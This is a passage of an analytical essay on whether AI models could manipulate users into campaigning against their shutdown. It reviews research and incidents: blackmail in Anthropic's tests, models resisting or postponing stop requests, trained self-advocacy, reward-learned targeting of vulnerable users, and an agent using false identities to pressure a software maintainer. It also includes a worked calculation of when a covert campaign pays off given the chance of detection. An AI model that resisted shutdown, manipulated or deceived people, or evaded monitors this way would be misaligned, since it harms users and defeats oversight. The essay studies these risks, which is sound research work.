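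How much a model could learn in this way depends on how long a period its reward covers. A reader of *Persona Parasitology* suggested that a model trained for engagement or upvotes could easily learn to write vaguely spiritual text when a conversation was already heading that way, because the approval would come at once. Steering a receptive user towards such topics would be somewhat harder to learn, since the approval would come several replies later. Learning to change a user's personality over months would require a reward based on many conversations or on the user's engagement months later. The reader thought that a version of GPT-4o able to do this reliably was still science fiction for the next couple of years.

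Training could also make pleas against shutdown more common, because an attached user may give a thumbs-up to a reply in which the persona says how much it fears deletion. Organising a campaign would be much harder to learn from these ratings, because the result comes weeks later and isn't rated. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the model stays in service, so training could produce a model that people don't want to lose without giving it a direct reason to preserve itself.

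### Manipulation of a small minority

Before the April update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) had tested how this kind of training could go wrong. It used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

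This makes the behaviour hard to catch. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who checks 50 users at random has about a 36% chance of meeting none of them (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Average satisfaction would also barely change. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users around the time of the April update, and 2% of them would be 10 million people. The researchers chose the 2% figure for their experiment, so it isn't an estimate of how many real users are vulnerable.

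The April update, about six months later, accidentally tested a similar reward on real people. It confirmed that rewarding approval can push a model towards flattery, but it did not confirm that the model had learned to single out vulnerable users. Since then, Cheng and You have shown that rewarding a small model for changing a listener's mind makes it more persuasive, though their listeners were also language models.

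The update came too late to explain the rise of Spiral Personas, and OpenAI's account doesn't cover the March 27 update that Lopez mainly suspects. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report how much each change had contributed. To isolate the effect of the reward for approval, it could train versions that differed only in that reward and measure how attached users became over several months, including how they reacted when a version was removed.

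### The models that developers keep

Developers also choose which models to release, keep and imitate, and these choices can favour a trait even if training doesn't reward it. Before a launch, OpenAI lets a small number of users try the new version and looks at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how they use it. A model that people keep returning to can look successful in such a test, whether they return because it helps them or because they have become attached to it.

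OpenAI released the April update partly for this reason. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI later said that launching it was "the wrong call".

The return of GPT-4o shows that users can also affect a decision after a model is in service. But keeping a model doesn't by itself pass on its traits, which reach a successor only if the developer imitates its style, uses its replies as training examples, or adjusts the new model until the old one's users stop complaining. OpenAI trains on some replies written by existing models, but it hasn't said which models or how many replies. If the replies came from a model that people had fought to keep, the successor could inherit some of the warmth that made them attached to it, and perhaps other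 habits that nobody meant to select.

A generation here can be as short as the gap between two updates or as long as a main model's time in service, which was about 15 months for GPT-4o. Developers have few chances to select, since they may compare only a handful of candidates every few months, while users can try and discard seeds every day. But a single choice by a developer changes the model for hundreds of millions of people at once.

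The pressure can also work in the opposite direction. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, even though its test users had liked it. A company that has faced a painful protest may prefer a successor that people are less likely to become attached to, or announce retirements earlier so users have time to adjust.

It is harder for outsiders to tell whether developers' choices pass on attachment than to identify the effects of text or rewards. A company may copy a popular style because it fears a protest, because the style sells, or because its staff like it too. Internal records of why it kept certain traits would help separate these explanations. So would comparing how strongly users became attached to successive models, as long as the comparison included models that developers rejected.

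### Filtering the text

Lopez recommended that AI companies leave all Spiralism content out of their training data. She also wanted them to leave out discussion of consciousness, so that a later model's claims to be self-aware would be more informative. In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas called such filtering an obvious step that would close only one of several routes.

A filter would have to be very thorough to prevent behaviours that a model can learn from only a few hundred examples. If the web contained 10,000 posts that paired a certain symbol with a certain kind of reply, a filter that caught 97% of them would leave 300, more than the 250 that were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. For a broader disposition, removing most of the text may help even if some gets through, as it did for Tice and colleagues.

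Adding good examples worked better than filtering in that study, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. Average scores across seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Many of the added documents show an AI that considers the harmful option and then rejects it. A model that has never read about such choices may not recognise one when it arises. To prepare a model for its own retirement, a developer could add accounts of AI systems that consider asking users for protection, explain why they won't, and help those users move to another model. A broad filter would also remove reports like Lopez's, which could help a model explain to a worried user what a Spiral Persona is.

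### Changing the reward, and what suppression may select

After the April update, OpenAI said it would refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It also added sycophancy to its launch checks and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user tests look good. Giving user approval less weight in the reward would address the cause more directly. Because manipulation may affect only a small minority of users, developers would also need to study the most attached users separately instead of relying on averages.

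Penalties for bad replies only affect replies the scoring system recognises as bad. If it penalises open flattery, a model can still earn approval through flattery that passes for honest praise. Similarly, a system that penalises "please don't let them delete me" may still give a high score to a reply in which the model questions whether the company has thought about its loyal users.

Similarly, Douglas expected that if developers trained against Spiral content or blocked it, subtler personas would appear, perhaps within months, with better camouflage and symbols that nobody had flagged yet. Filtering training data for spirals and alchemical symbols could have the same effect, because it would remove posts that contain them and leave the next model to train on posts that express the same plea in ordinary language. Douglas suggested examining any such evasions afterward to see whether they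 resembled careful reasoning or the results of trial and error.

Anthropic's experience shows that training a model to behave well in tests can hide problems elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on scenarios that closely resembled their tests. Examples that only showed the assistant refusing to misbehave reduced misalignment from 22% to 15%, while examples that also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on these scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

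Training the model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well on the tests, used a small fraction of the text, and carried over better to other situations. This suggests a developer worried about pleas against shutdown should train a model on the reasons for accepting retirement and then test it in situations the training didn't cover.

Evasion would probably develop faster in seeds than in manifestos. Someone who posts a seed soon learns whether moderators removed it and whether it worked for other people, and can reword it the same day. Someone who writes a manifesto never learns whether a training filter caught it, and any selection for getting past that filter has to wait for the next model. That delay gives developers time to update the filter, if they check what got through.

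## When an AI system would try to win people over on purpose

Training can make a model plead for its survival out of habit, without any plan. Planned influence requires more of the system, and few experiments test for it directly. Most test something simpler, such as whether a model obeys an order to stop, so they provide evidence about only some of the conditions for a deliberate campaign.

### What a campaign would require

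Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, name three abilities that an AI system would need to manipulate people: awareness of its own situation, strategic planning, and theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want). It would also need a motive. They mainly consider a system operating inside the company that built it and targeting employees. Some employees might advocate for the system in good faith because it had persuaded them that it had moral claims and that its restrictions violated those claims.

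An AI system would need the same abilities to campaign publicly against a shutdown, as well as an aim that lasts beyond a single conversation. That aim could come from its weights or from a stored file.

The system also has to know that a shutdown or retraining is coming. A model's training text usually ends before anyone announces its retirement, so it would have to find out from a user, a web search or documents it handles in its tasks. Retraining would be harder to find out about, because developers often do it without announcing it first.

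An AI system that knows its shutdown date can use that knowledge only if it believes people can change the decision and has some idea of which people can. Accounts of how users got GPT-4o back could lead later models to believe that people can change such decisions.

To win people over on purpose, an AI system has to carry its plan from one conversation to the next. Chat memory makes this possible with a single user, but copies of a model that talk to different users normally can't access each other's conversations. They may not need to, because copies with the same weights could reach the same conclusion separately, just as drivers who have never met all leave early to avoid the same traffic. That could look like a coordinated campaign, but no copy could track the others' progress or call off the effort if it began to backfire.

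Finally, the system needs a reason to choose persuasion over its other options. It could accept the decision, or state its objections to the developer and take no further action. It could also resist in a way that doesn't depend on public opinion, such as copying itself to another computer.

More capable systems will probably meet several of these conditions without anyone intending it. For example, a system that can plan a persuasion campaign can probably also look up its own retirement date. But greater ability doesn't by itself give a system the aim of staying in operation or the willingness to manipulate people to achieve it, and most of the disagreement is about those two conditions.

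### Why many aims could favour staying in service

Suppose a charity asks an AI agent to raise as much money as possible over ten years. It can't raise money after someone switches it off, so staying on helps it do its job even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. The same is true of many other long-running jobs. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final aims have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones.

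In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) breaks the argument into steps. For a wide range of aims, an agent is more likely to succeed if it preserves itself. Agents with those aims are therefore likely to try to preserve themselves, and so likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects that an agent may have many aims at once. Staying on may help with one of them and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. To know what the agent will do, we need to know all its aims and how much weight it gives each. The charity's agent might care about both raising money and following the charity's instructions. If it cares more about following instructions, it will stop when told. A successor may also be able to serve an aim equally well, so a system that wants its users to get good advice has a reason to welcome a better model.

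Another of Thorstad's objections has less force here. He is addressing arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and he points out that a catastrophe would frustrate many aims, so agents with those aims have a reason not to resist a shutdown that would prevent one. But keeping a chatbot in service for another year would be nothing like a catastrophe, so most aims would give a system no such reason to refrain from campaigning to stay in service.

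The philosopher Elliott Thornley has given the argument a mathematical form, which Thorstad also examines. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to bring the pressing about. Let p be the chance that someone presses the button, U the value the agent expects if nobody does, and P the value it expects if somebody does. In a simplified version of the model, the agent's prospects are worth

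(1 − p) × U + p × P

If U is greater than P, lowering p improves the agent's prospects, so it tries to prevent the button from being pressed. If P is greater, it tries to get the button pressed. Thornley proves a more general result from six assumptions, most of them rules about consistent preferences. One of the others is that the agent's preferences depend only on what happens after it has interfered with the button, not on the interference itself. A system with a preference against deceiving its users would break this assumption, because it would count the deception against a campaign even if the campaign succeeded.

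Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has made a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting found on a walk, but it drops the thing when he asks. An AI system could similarly prefer to keep running and still stop when told to. That would prevent disobedience but not recruitment. A dog that obeys every command to drop its food may still learn to eat behind a bush, where its owner won't see it and give the command. A system that would accept any order to shut down could likewise try to keep people from giving one.

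So the argument is a good reason to expect that survival will be useful to many systems. But a particular system might not judge a campaign to win people over worthwhile, or might have other aims that rule one out.

### When the risk would be worth taking

The agent in Thornley's model has an option that by definition lowers the chance of shutdown. A real system would have to estimate whether a campaign to win people over would lower that chance, because a developer that discovered the campaign might retire the system sooner.

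Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system cares only about staying in service. If it keeps silent, the developer has a 10% chance of keeping it. If it campaigns among its users and the developer doesn't notice, the chance rises to 30%. If the developer does notice, the chance falls to 0%. Let q be the chance that the developer notices:

chance of staying, with a campaign = 0.3 × (1 − q)

Campaigning is better than silence if this comes to more than 10%, which happens when q is below two thirds. If q is 50%, campaigning gives the system a 15% chance of staying. If q is 80%, the chance is 6%, so the system would do better to keep quiet.

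The threshold depends on what the system has to lose:

campaign pays if q < 1 − (chance if silent ÷ chance if unnoticed)

If a silent system had a 25% chance of staying, the threshold would fall from 67% to about 17%. If a silent system had no chance of staying, a campaign would improve its odds unless the developer was certain to notice it. A developer could therefore make a campaign less attractive by giving a well-behaved system some chance of continued use, as well as by getting better at detection.

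The more people an AI system asks for help, the more likely its developer is to find out. Suppose each request has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of alerting the developer. After about 1,100 requests, each in a separate conversation, the chance that at least one has done so reaches two thirds, and a popular chatbot could have that many conversations within minutes. A quiet approach to a few people with influence over the shutdown decision would be much harder to notice. In this respect, the scenario of Dassanayake and colleagues, in which a system tries to win over its own developer's staff, is more worrying than one in which it appeals to the public.

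The model leaves out a lot. In it, the system cares only about survival, but even a modest dislike of manipulation could be enough to rule out a campaign. If staying in service is worth 1 to the system and manipulating people subtracts 0.2, the best possible result of a campaign is 0.3 − 0.2, which is no better than silence. The model also omits open advocacy, in which the system tells everyone, including the developer, that it would like to continue. And a developer that notices a campaign may not be free to end it. If thousands of users already care about the system, exposure might draw more of them into the campaign, and the system's chance of staying wouldn't fall to zero.

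A real system would also have to estimate these probabilities, and it might estimate them badly. A reckless system could campaign when it was unlikely to succeed. That would make it easier to detect, though its users might already have become attached to it.

### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's agentic misalignment study, published in June 2025, gave models both a reason to resist shutdown and an obvious means of doing so. In the scenario Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could infer from a fictional company's emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Dassanayake and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement.

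The scenario supplied most of the conditions for planned influence. The emails revealed the coming shutdown, identified a person who could stop it, and gave the model something to use against that person. Everything happened in one session, so the model didn't have to remember a plan or coordinate with other copies. We therefore can't infer much from the high rate about how often a model would find such an opportunity on its own, but it is evidence that models won't always accept a shutdown when they see a way to prevent it.

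In one version of the study, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement had the same priorities as they did. Most models still resorted to blackmail, which is hard to explain as loyalty to an unfinished task. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others distrusted the claim about the replacement, and sometimes a model declared self-preservation critical. The researchers suspected a combination of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up, but they couldn't tell how much each contributed.

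Blackmail also differs from recruitment. It forces one person to act against their will and makes an enemy who may report it, while an advocate acts willingly and may bring in others. A model prepared to blackmail someone might also be prepared to persuade people, which breaks fewer rules. But the two require different skills, so we can't infer from a model's blackmail rate how well it would do at the slower task of building a following. Anthropic has since made blackmail much rarer in its models through further training.

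### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether models would resist shutdown when they had nothing to threaten people with. As Thorstad reports, they asked 13 models to work through a list of maths problems and to run a small program to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a message that running the program again would start a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

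The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was 67% when it was told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. These figures depend on the exact set-up. *Existential Indifference* (2026), which summarises more than 100,000 of Palisade's trials, reports resistance as high as 97% despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

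Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the instructions were still unclear. A model was supposed to both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it may have been unclear how it should shut itself down. When the team told three leading models to keep asking for the next task, resistance disappeared. It stayed at zero even when the team said that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If a drive to survive had caused the earlier resistance, that news should have brought it back.

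Unclear instructions therefore explain much of what happened in this experiment. Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and that nearly all the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified came from Grok 4.

The reply doesn't resolve the underlying worry. A model that disables the shutdown script because it can't finish its maths if it is off has followed the reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts, even if it would have obeyed a clearer order. Developers can write such an order only for situations they foresee, and they might not foresee a future system appealing to its users to keep it on.

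The source of the motive still matters for recruitment, because a motive that comes from a task ends with the task. Finishing a list of maths problems gives a model no reason to try to stay in service next month, but an open-ended job, such as running a forum or raising money for a charity, might.

### How 2026 models respond to an order to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in 63,000 trials. They used records of agents working on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and of real developers working with an AI assistant. They cut each record off at ten random points, inserted a request to stop, and asked the tested model to respond. The requests gave different reasons, from a cancelled task to an emergency elsewhere in the company. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came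 from its operator.

The models usually stopped. They failed to do so in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer sessions. In an earlier set of runs, the researchers had sent the same requests as plain text, with no signature and no way to check who had sent them. They had also hidden stop requests in files that the models read during their work, where a model should ignore them. The results on Terminal-Bench show how much depended on being able to check:

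| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Wrongly stopped by a hidden request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

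Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests to stop on these tasks and none of the signed ones. It also ignored almost all the hidden requests, so much of its behaviour was probably caution about who was giving the orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly anyone. It would score better than Claude on a test that counts only refusals, although a stranger could exploit its obedience.

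Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, 61% of them came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. The most common reason models gave in these sessions, in 26% of failures, was that the task came first. In another 21% the model called the request suspicious, and in 19% it agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. When Kimi K3 was warned about its budget and ordered to stop, it took the warning as a reason to hurry up and apply its fix. None of the main categories of reasons was a wish to survive, but 8% to 17% of failures were classed as "other", depending on the set of tasks, and about half of those on SWE-bench came with no stated reason. The reasons a model gives may also not be what caused its behaviour.

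Models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test. To check how obvious these tests were, the researchers asked two other models to judge whether each transcript came from an evaluation. The programming benchmarks were easy to identify, but the developer sessions scored about the same as transcripts from real use. The low failure rate in the developer sessions is therefore less likely to be the result of models recognising a test, although the judges may not detect the same clues as the tested models.

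Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score, which is the main limitation for the question of recruitment. They suggest giving agents some influence over whether and when the shutdown request arrives. They also tested only aims that came from the task, not aims that a model might have acquired in training.

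A test by Migliarini and colleagues comes closer to persuasion. *Existential Indifference* describes a test in which a model advises on whether to replace one piece of software with another. The model sometimes plays the software already in use and sometimes the proposed replacement. It counts as biased if it invents costs of switching to argue against its own replacement but dismisses equivalent costs when it would be the one taking over. A biased model could influence the decision without organising anything, whenever a manager asked for its advice, and the manager would have trouble spotting the bias in a single answer. But the model might only tend to argue for whichever side it has been assigned, with no aim that lasts beyond the answer.

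Models may also act on behalf of one another. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research into this behaviour, which the researchers call "peer preservation". They suggested that models might be copying the way people protect loved ones and strangers, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". If peer preservation extended to conversations with the public, a user who asked one company's chatbot about the retirement of a rival's model might get a sympathetic answer rather than a neutral one. That answer could be more convincing because the chatbot would have no stake of its own.

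### Models trained to argue for themselves

Even when a model clearly chooses to keep running, the choice doesn't reveal a motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) gives this warning about its own test, in which a very small model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented scenarios. The warning applies even more to a model that researchers have trained to argue for its survival.

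de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small Qwen model to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. The training examples were single replies that pointed to what people would lose in a shutdown, such as accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. The researchers then tested it in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Another model played the user for up to eight turns, and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10.

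In one conversation, the model worked on a university help desk that was about to move to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident and said they didn't want a sales pitch. The model kept recommending that the university leave it available during the move, citing its experience with earlier problems and the risks of the transition. The judge gave it 8 out of 10 for clear advocacy, but noted no refusal or deception. Recruitment in ordinary work could look roughly like this. Each argument is reasonable, and a busy manager might accept it without considering that the model benefits.

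The behaviour was strongest after training on replies that spelled out the model's own stake in continuing, and weaker after training on replies that recommended continuation only for practical reasons. So a developer could install this kind of advocacy with a fairly simple method, and it would carry over to situations the examples didn't cover. But because the researchers trained the model to behave this way, their experiment can't show whether a model would develop the behaviour without such examples.

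Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, trained five small models with rewards instead of examples. Each model answered questions such as "Do you fear death?" and scored its own answers, with higher scores for stronger expressions of feeling, intention and self-awareness. The models learned to give such answers. The researchers' definition of human-like behaviour included self-preservation, so a trained model that said it wanted to continue was giving the kind of answer they had rewarded. The experiment ran on ordinary gaming graphics cards, so someone could train a small model at home to plead not to be shut down.

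In an experiment summarised by Ishikawa and colleagues, Chua and colleagues trained models on text that described the model as conscious but did not mention shutdown. The models nevertheless expressed sadness about shutdown, dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a desire for lasting memory and autonomy. They remained cooperative on practical tasks. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in two openly available models.

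This suggests that models have learned to associate claims of consciousness with wishes for survival, perhaps because human writing so often joins them. A persona that says it has awakened may then ask to be kept, even if its seed doesn't mention survival. That would explain many of the pleas from Spiral Personas without assuming any planning. It doesn't settle whether an ordinary model wishes to survive before anyone trains or prompts it to claim consciousness.

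*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible way to detect this kind of hidden behaviour. The researchers trained one small model to argue against its own shutdown only when its instructions said that nobody would review its replies, and compared it with a control model that lacked this behaviour. Ten standard attempts to bring out the behaviour failed to tell the two models apart. The researchers then briefly trained both on open examples of arguing against shutdown, changing only about 5% of each model's trainable numbers. The model with the hidden behaviour learned to argue against shutdown faster than the control.

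This difference also appeared in behaviours that nobody had deliberately installed. Gemma 3, for example, tends to express distress in long conversations, and it learned to do so openly with less retraining than two other models needed. Researchers could also retrain ordinary models to plead against shutdown, then compare how easily each model learns the pleas with how easily other models do, and with how easily it learns unrelated behaviours. A model that learned the pleas unusually easily would already have some tendency towards them. That would not show that it could plan or had an aim beyond the reply.

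### A maintainer under pressure

The clearest case so far of an AI agent deliberately pressuring a real person outside a company had nothing to do with its own survival. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered it in July 2026 and disclosed it on August 4. AISI was testing seven models on a difficult computer security exercise, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the safety filters in the public versions.

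An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get a harmful change accepted into a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent altered its earlier work to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student had warned the maintainer, and that he began to doubt his conclusions after reading replies from two of the agent's accounts. He tested the code in a safe environment and confirmed that he had been right.

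The agent was trying to complete the exercise, and had wrongly concluded that the maintainer's project would give it a way into the system it was supposed to reach. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI regards the deception as a by-product of persistence with a hard problem. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its limits, but agents also behaved this way in runs with correct instructions.

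The agent nevertheless did several things that a campaign would require. It identified a person whose decision mattered, tried to change that decision, and adapted when its first approach failed. It also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. A system could use the same methods to avoid retirement. If its task depended on staying in service, it might do so without caring about survival for its own sake.

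AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in a single line of activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These numbers come from one unusual exercise, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents would behave this way in everyday use. AISI also had mixed evidence about whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, the case is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive someone, but the maintainer still had to resist the same pressure.

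## How users become advocates and what their campaigns achieve

Nobody has caught an AI system recruiting its users the way the agent tried to pressure the maintainer. But users have campaigned twice to keep GPT-4o in service. OpenAI gave way in August 2025 and refused in February 2026. These campaigns are the best evidence available on what turns users into advocates and how far advocates can change a developer's decision.

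### GPT-4o's two withdrawals

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest run since the original model, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and several other models the same day, with no notice period, as the programmer Willison (2025) pointed out. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users who reopened old conversations got GPT-5 instead.

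Complaints soon filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Sam Altman promised to bring the model back for paying users. Reports of how long this took range from less than a day to three days. Altman said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work was a mistake, and that OpenAI would watch GPT-4o's usage when deciding how long to keep it.

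The model stayed available for another six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o and three other older models from ChatGPT on February 13. That gave users 15 days' warning, although Altman had pledged "plenty of notice", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

Users had more time to organise than in August. They planned demonstrations outside OpenAI's offices, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and sent thousands of messages about GPT-4o to a podcast's live chat while Altman was a guest. A petition had 21,900 signatures on the Tuesday after the retirement, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026), and later passed 23,000.

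Some of those people probably signed as part of the earlier, successful campaign, before the February decision, since Government Technology reports that the petition began circulating during the first withdrawal. Gizmochina's *Over 22000 Sign Petition to Save GPT-4o as OpenAI Retires Popular Model* (2026) dates the petition to April 2025, but GPT-4o was still the default then and nobody had threatened to remove it.

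OpenAI went ahead with retiring GPT-4o on February 13. Business and education customers could still use it inside customised chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), and software developers can still pay to use a version from November 2024. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-4o for company or help therefore lost access to it, but OpenAI didn't switch the model off.

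### How many people were affected

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but didn't say how many people that was. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the number at about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. *When a model feels like a lifeline*, a forum post by a user, put it at 700,000, based on 700 million total users.

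The percentage also depends on whom OpenAI counted. Since August, only paying users had been able to choose GPT-4o. If one ChatGPT user in twenty pays, and OpenAI divided by all its users, the share among people who had the choice was twenty times as high:

0.1% ÷ 5% = 2%

The campaign made a similar objection, which is fair, but even 2% is a small minority. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) adds that ChatGPT had been automatically switching people to other models for months. If OpenAI counted usage by the model people selected, the switching wouldn't have lowered the figure directly, though it may have led some people to stop selecting GPT-4o.

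### Reliance and attachment

The most detailed evidence on the August protest comes from *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 381 accounts on X over nine days. She and a second coder read them all. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it, mostly for work. About 6% did both.

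These are percentages of posts, not people. The ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of the posts, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. Most posts (59%) fit none of the ten categories of attachment and reliance, so we can't infer much about the typical participant's motives, and even less about users who were upset but never posted.

Some attached users had named their chatbot and thought of it as existing only in GPT-4o. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Users outside the English-speaking world were attached too. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described crying all morning and asked for the right to choose the earlier model.

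Others had practical complaints. A person running a creative business said that losing GPT-4o without notice was a huge blow, and many found GPT-5 less creative or less reliable. These users had learned the model's quirks and adapted their work to them, so a newer model could leave them worse off even if it scored higher on tests. Wu also found, in her larger collection of 61,846 posts running to March 2026, that people objected to the quality of the replacement and to how OpenAI had made its decisions, as well as to losing a relationship.

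Comparing petitions suggests that a model's character affects how many people campaign to keep it. OpenAI withdrew o3, a model known more for reasoning than for warmth, on the same day in August. A petition called *Save ChatGPT o3* has 52 signatures, against a goal of 10,000. However, far fewer people had used o3, and how many signatures a petition gets depends heavily on who promotes it.

### Belief that the model has a mind

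Someone who thinks a chatbot can suffer has a reason to defend it even if they don't use it themselves. Surveys suggest that a substantial minority of people could come to hold this view. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, published in 2025, about one in five American adults thought some AI system was already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. But 69% wanted to ban the development of sentient AI, so people who are concerned for such systems don't necessarily want more of them in use.

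Survey answers depend on how the question is asked. When Dreksler and colleagues asked for probabilities, also in 2025, the median American adult gave a 5% chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 30% chance that one would exist by 2034. Many people are evidently unsure, and a persona they have talked to for months might influence them more than an abstract argument would.

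The United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR) shows how such a belief can lead people to form an organisation. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded it and treats a ChatGPT persona called Maya as his co-founder. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that the persona had appeared to encourage the group's creation during chats on GPT-4o and had chosen the group's name. UFAIR's aims include protecting AI systems from deletion. It says someone should watch over AI systems in case one is conscious, but doesn't claim that all of them are.

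That month Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, warned about "seemingly conscious AI". He argued that companies would soon be able to build systems with all the outward signs of consciousness, and that many people would believe these systems were conscious so strongly that they would campaign for AI rights, model welfare and even AI citizenship. He saw no evidence that current systems were conscious and wanted developers not to build systems that seemed conscious.

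One reply is that the campaigners might be right. Long, Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future. If one were, its users might be among the first to speak up for it, and other people would be slower to listen if they were used to treating all such users as deluded. Suleyman could answer that the same users would speak up just as sincerely for a system that felt nothing.

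Both points can be true, because a user's conviction mostly reflects what the chatbot has written, and developers can train a model to write about its feelings whether or not it has any. The number of people who believe a system is conscious is therefore poor evidence either way. Determining whether these advocates are right requires other evidence, such as studies of how the system works.

Users didn't need any such belief to defend GPT-4o. The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the model a "cognitive prosthetic" and an accessibility aid, and based its case on what users would lose. The campaign demanded continued access, public release of the weights and an apology. It also objected to Suleyman's warning, which it thought had encouraged journalists to treat grieving users as mentally ill.

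The campaign also surveyed 604 users. Among those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapist viewed this positively and none reported a negative view. People who answer a campaign's survey are likely to share its opinions, so these figures can't show how GPT-4o affects disabled users in general. Still, some advocates had concluded, perhaps correctly, that the product helped them and its replacement didn't, and the figures make it hard to describe the advocates as people who had simply mistaken a program for a person.

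### The threat of loss

Users had been growing attached to GPT-4o and reliant on it for more than a year before anyone organised to defend it. Its removal gave them a reason to act and someone to blame. Lai concluded that being denied a choice was a key catalyst in turning private grievances into a collective protest about rights.

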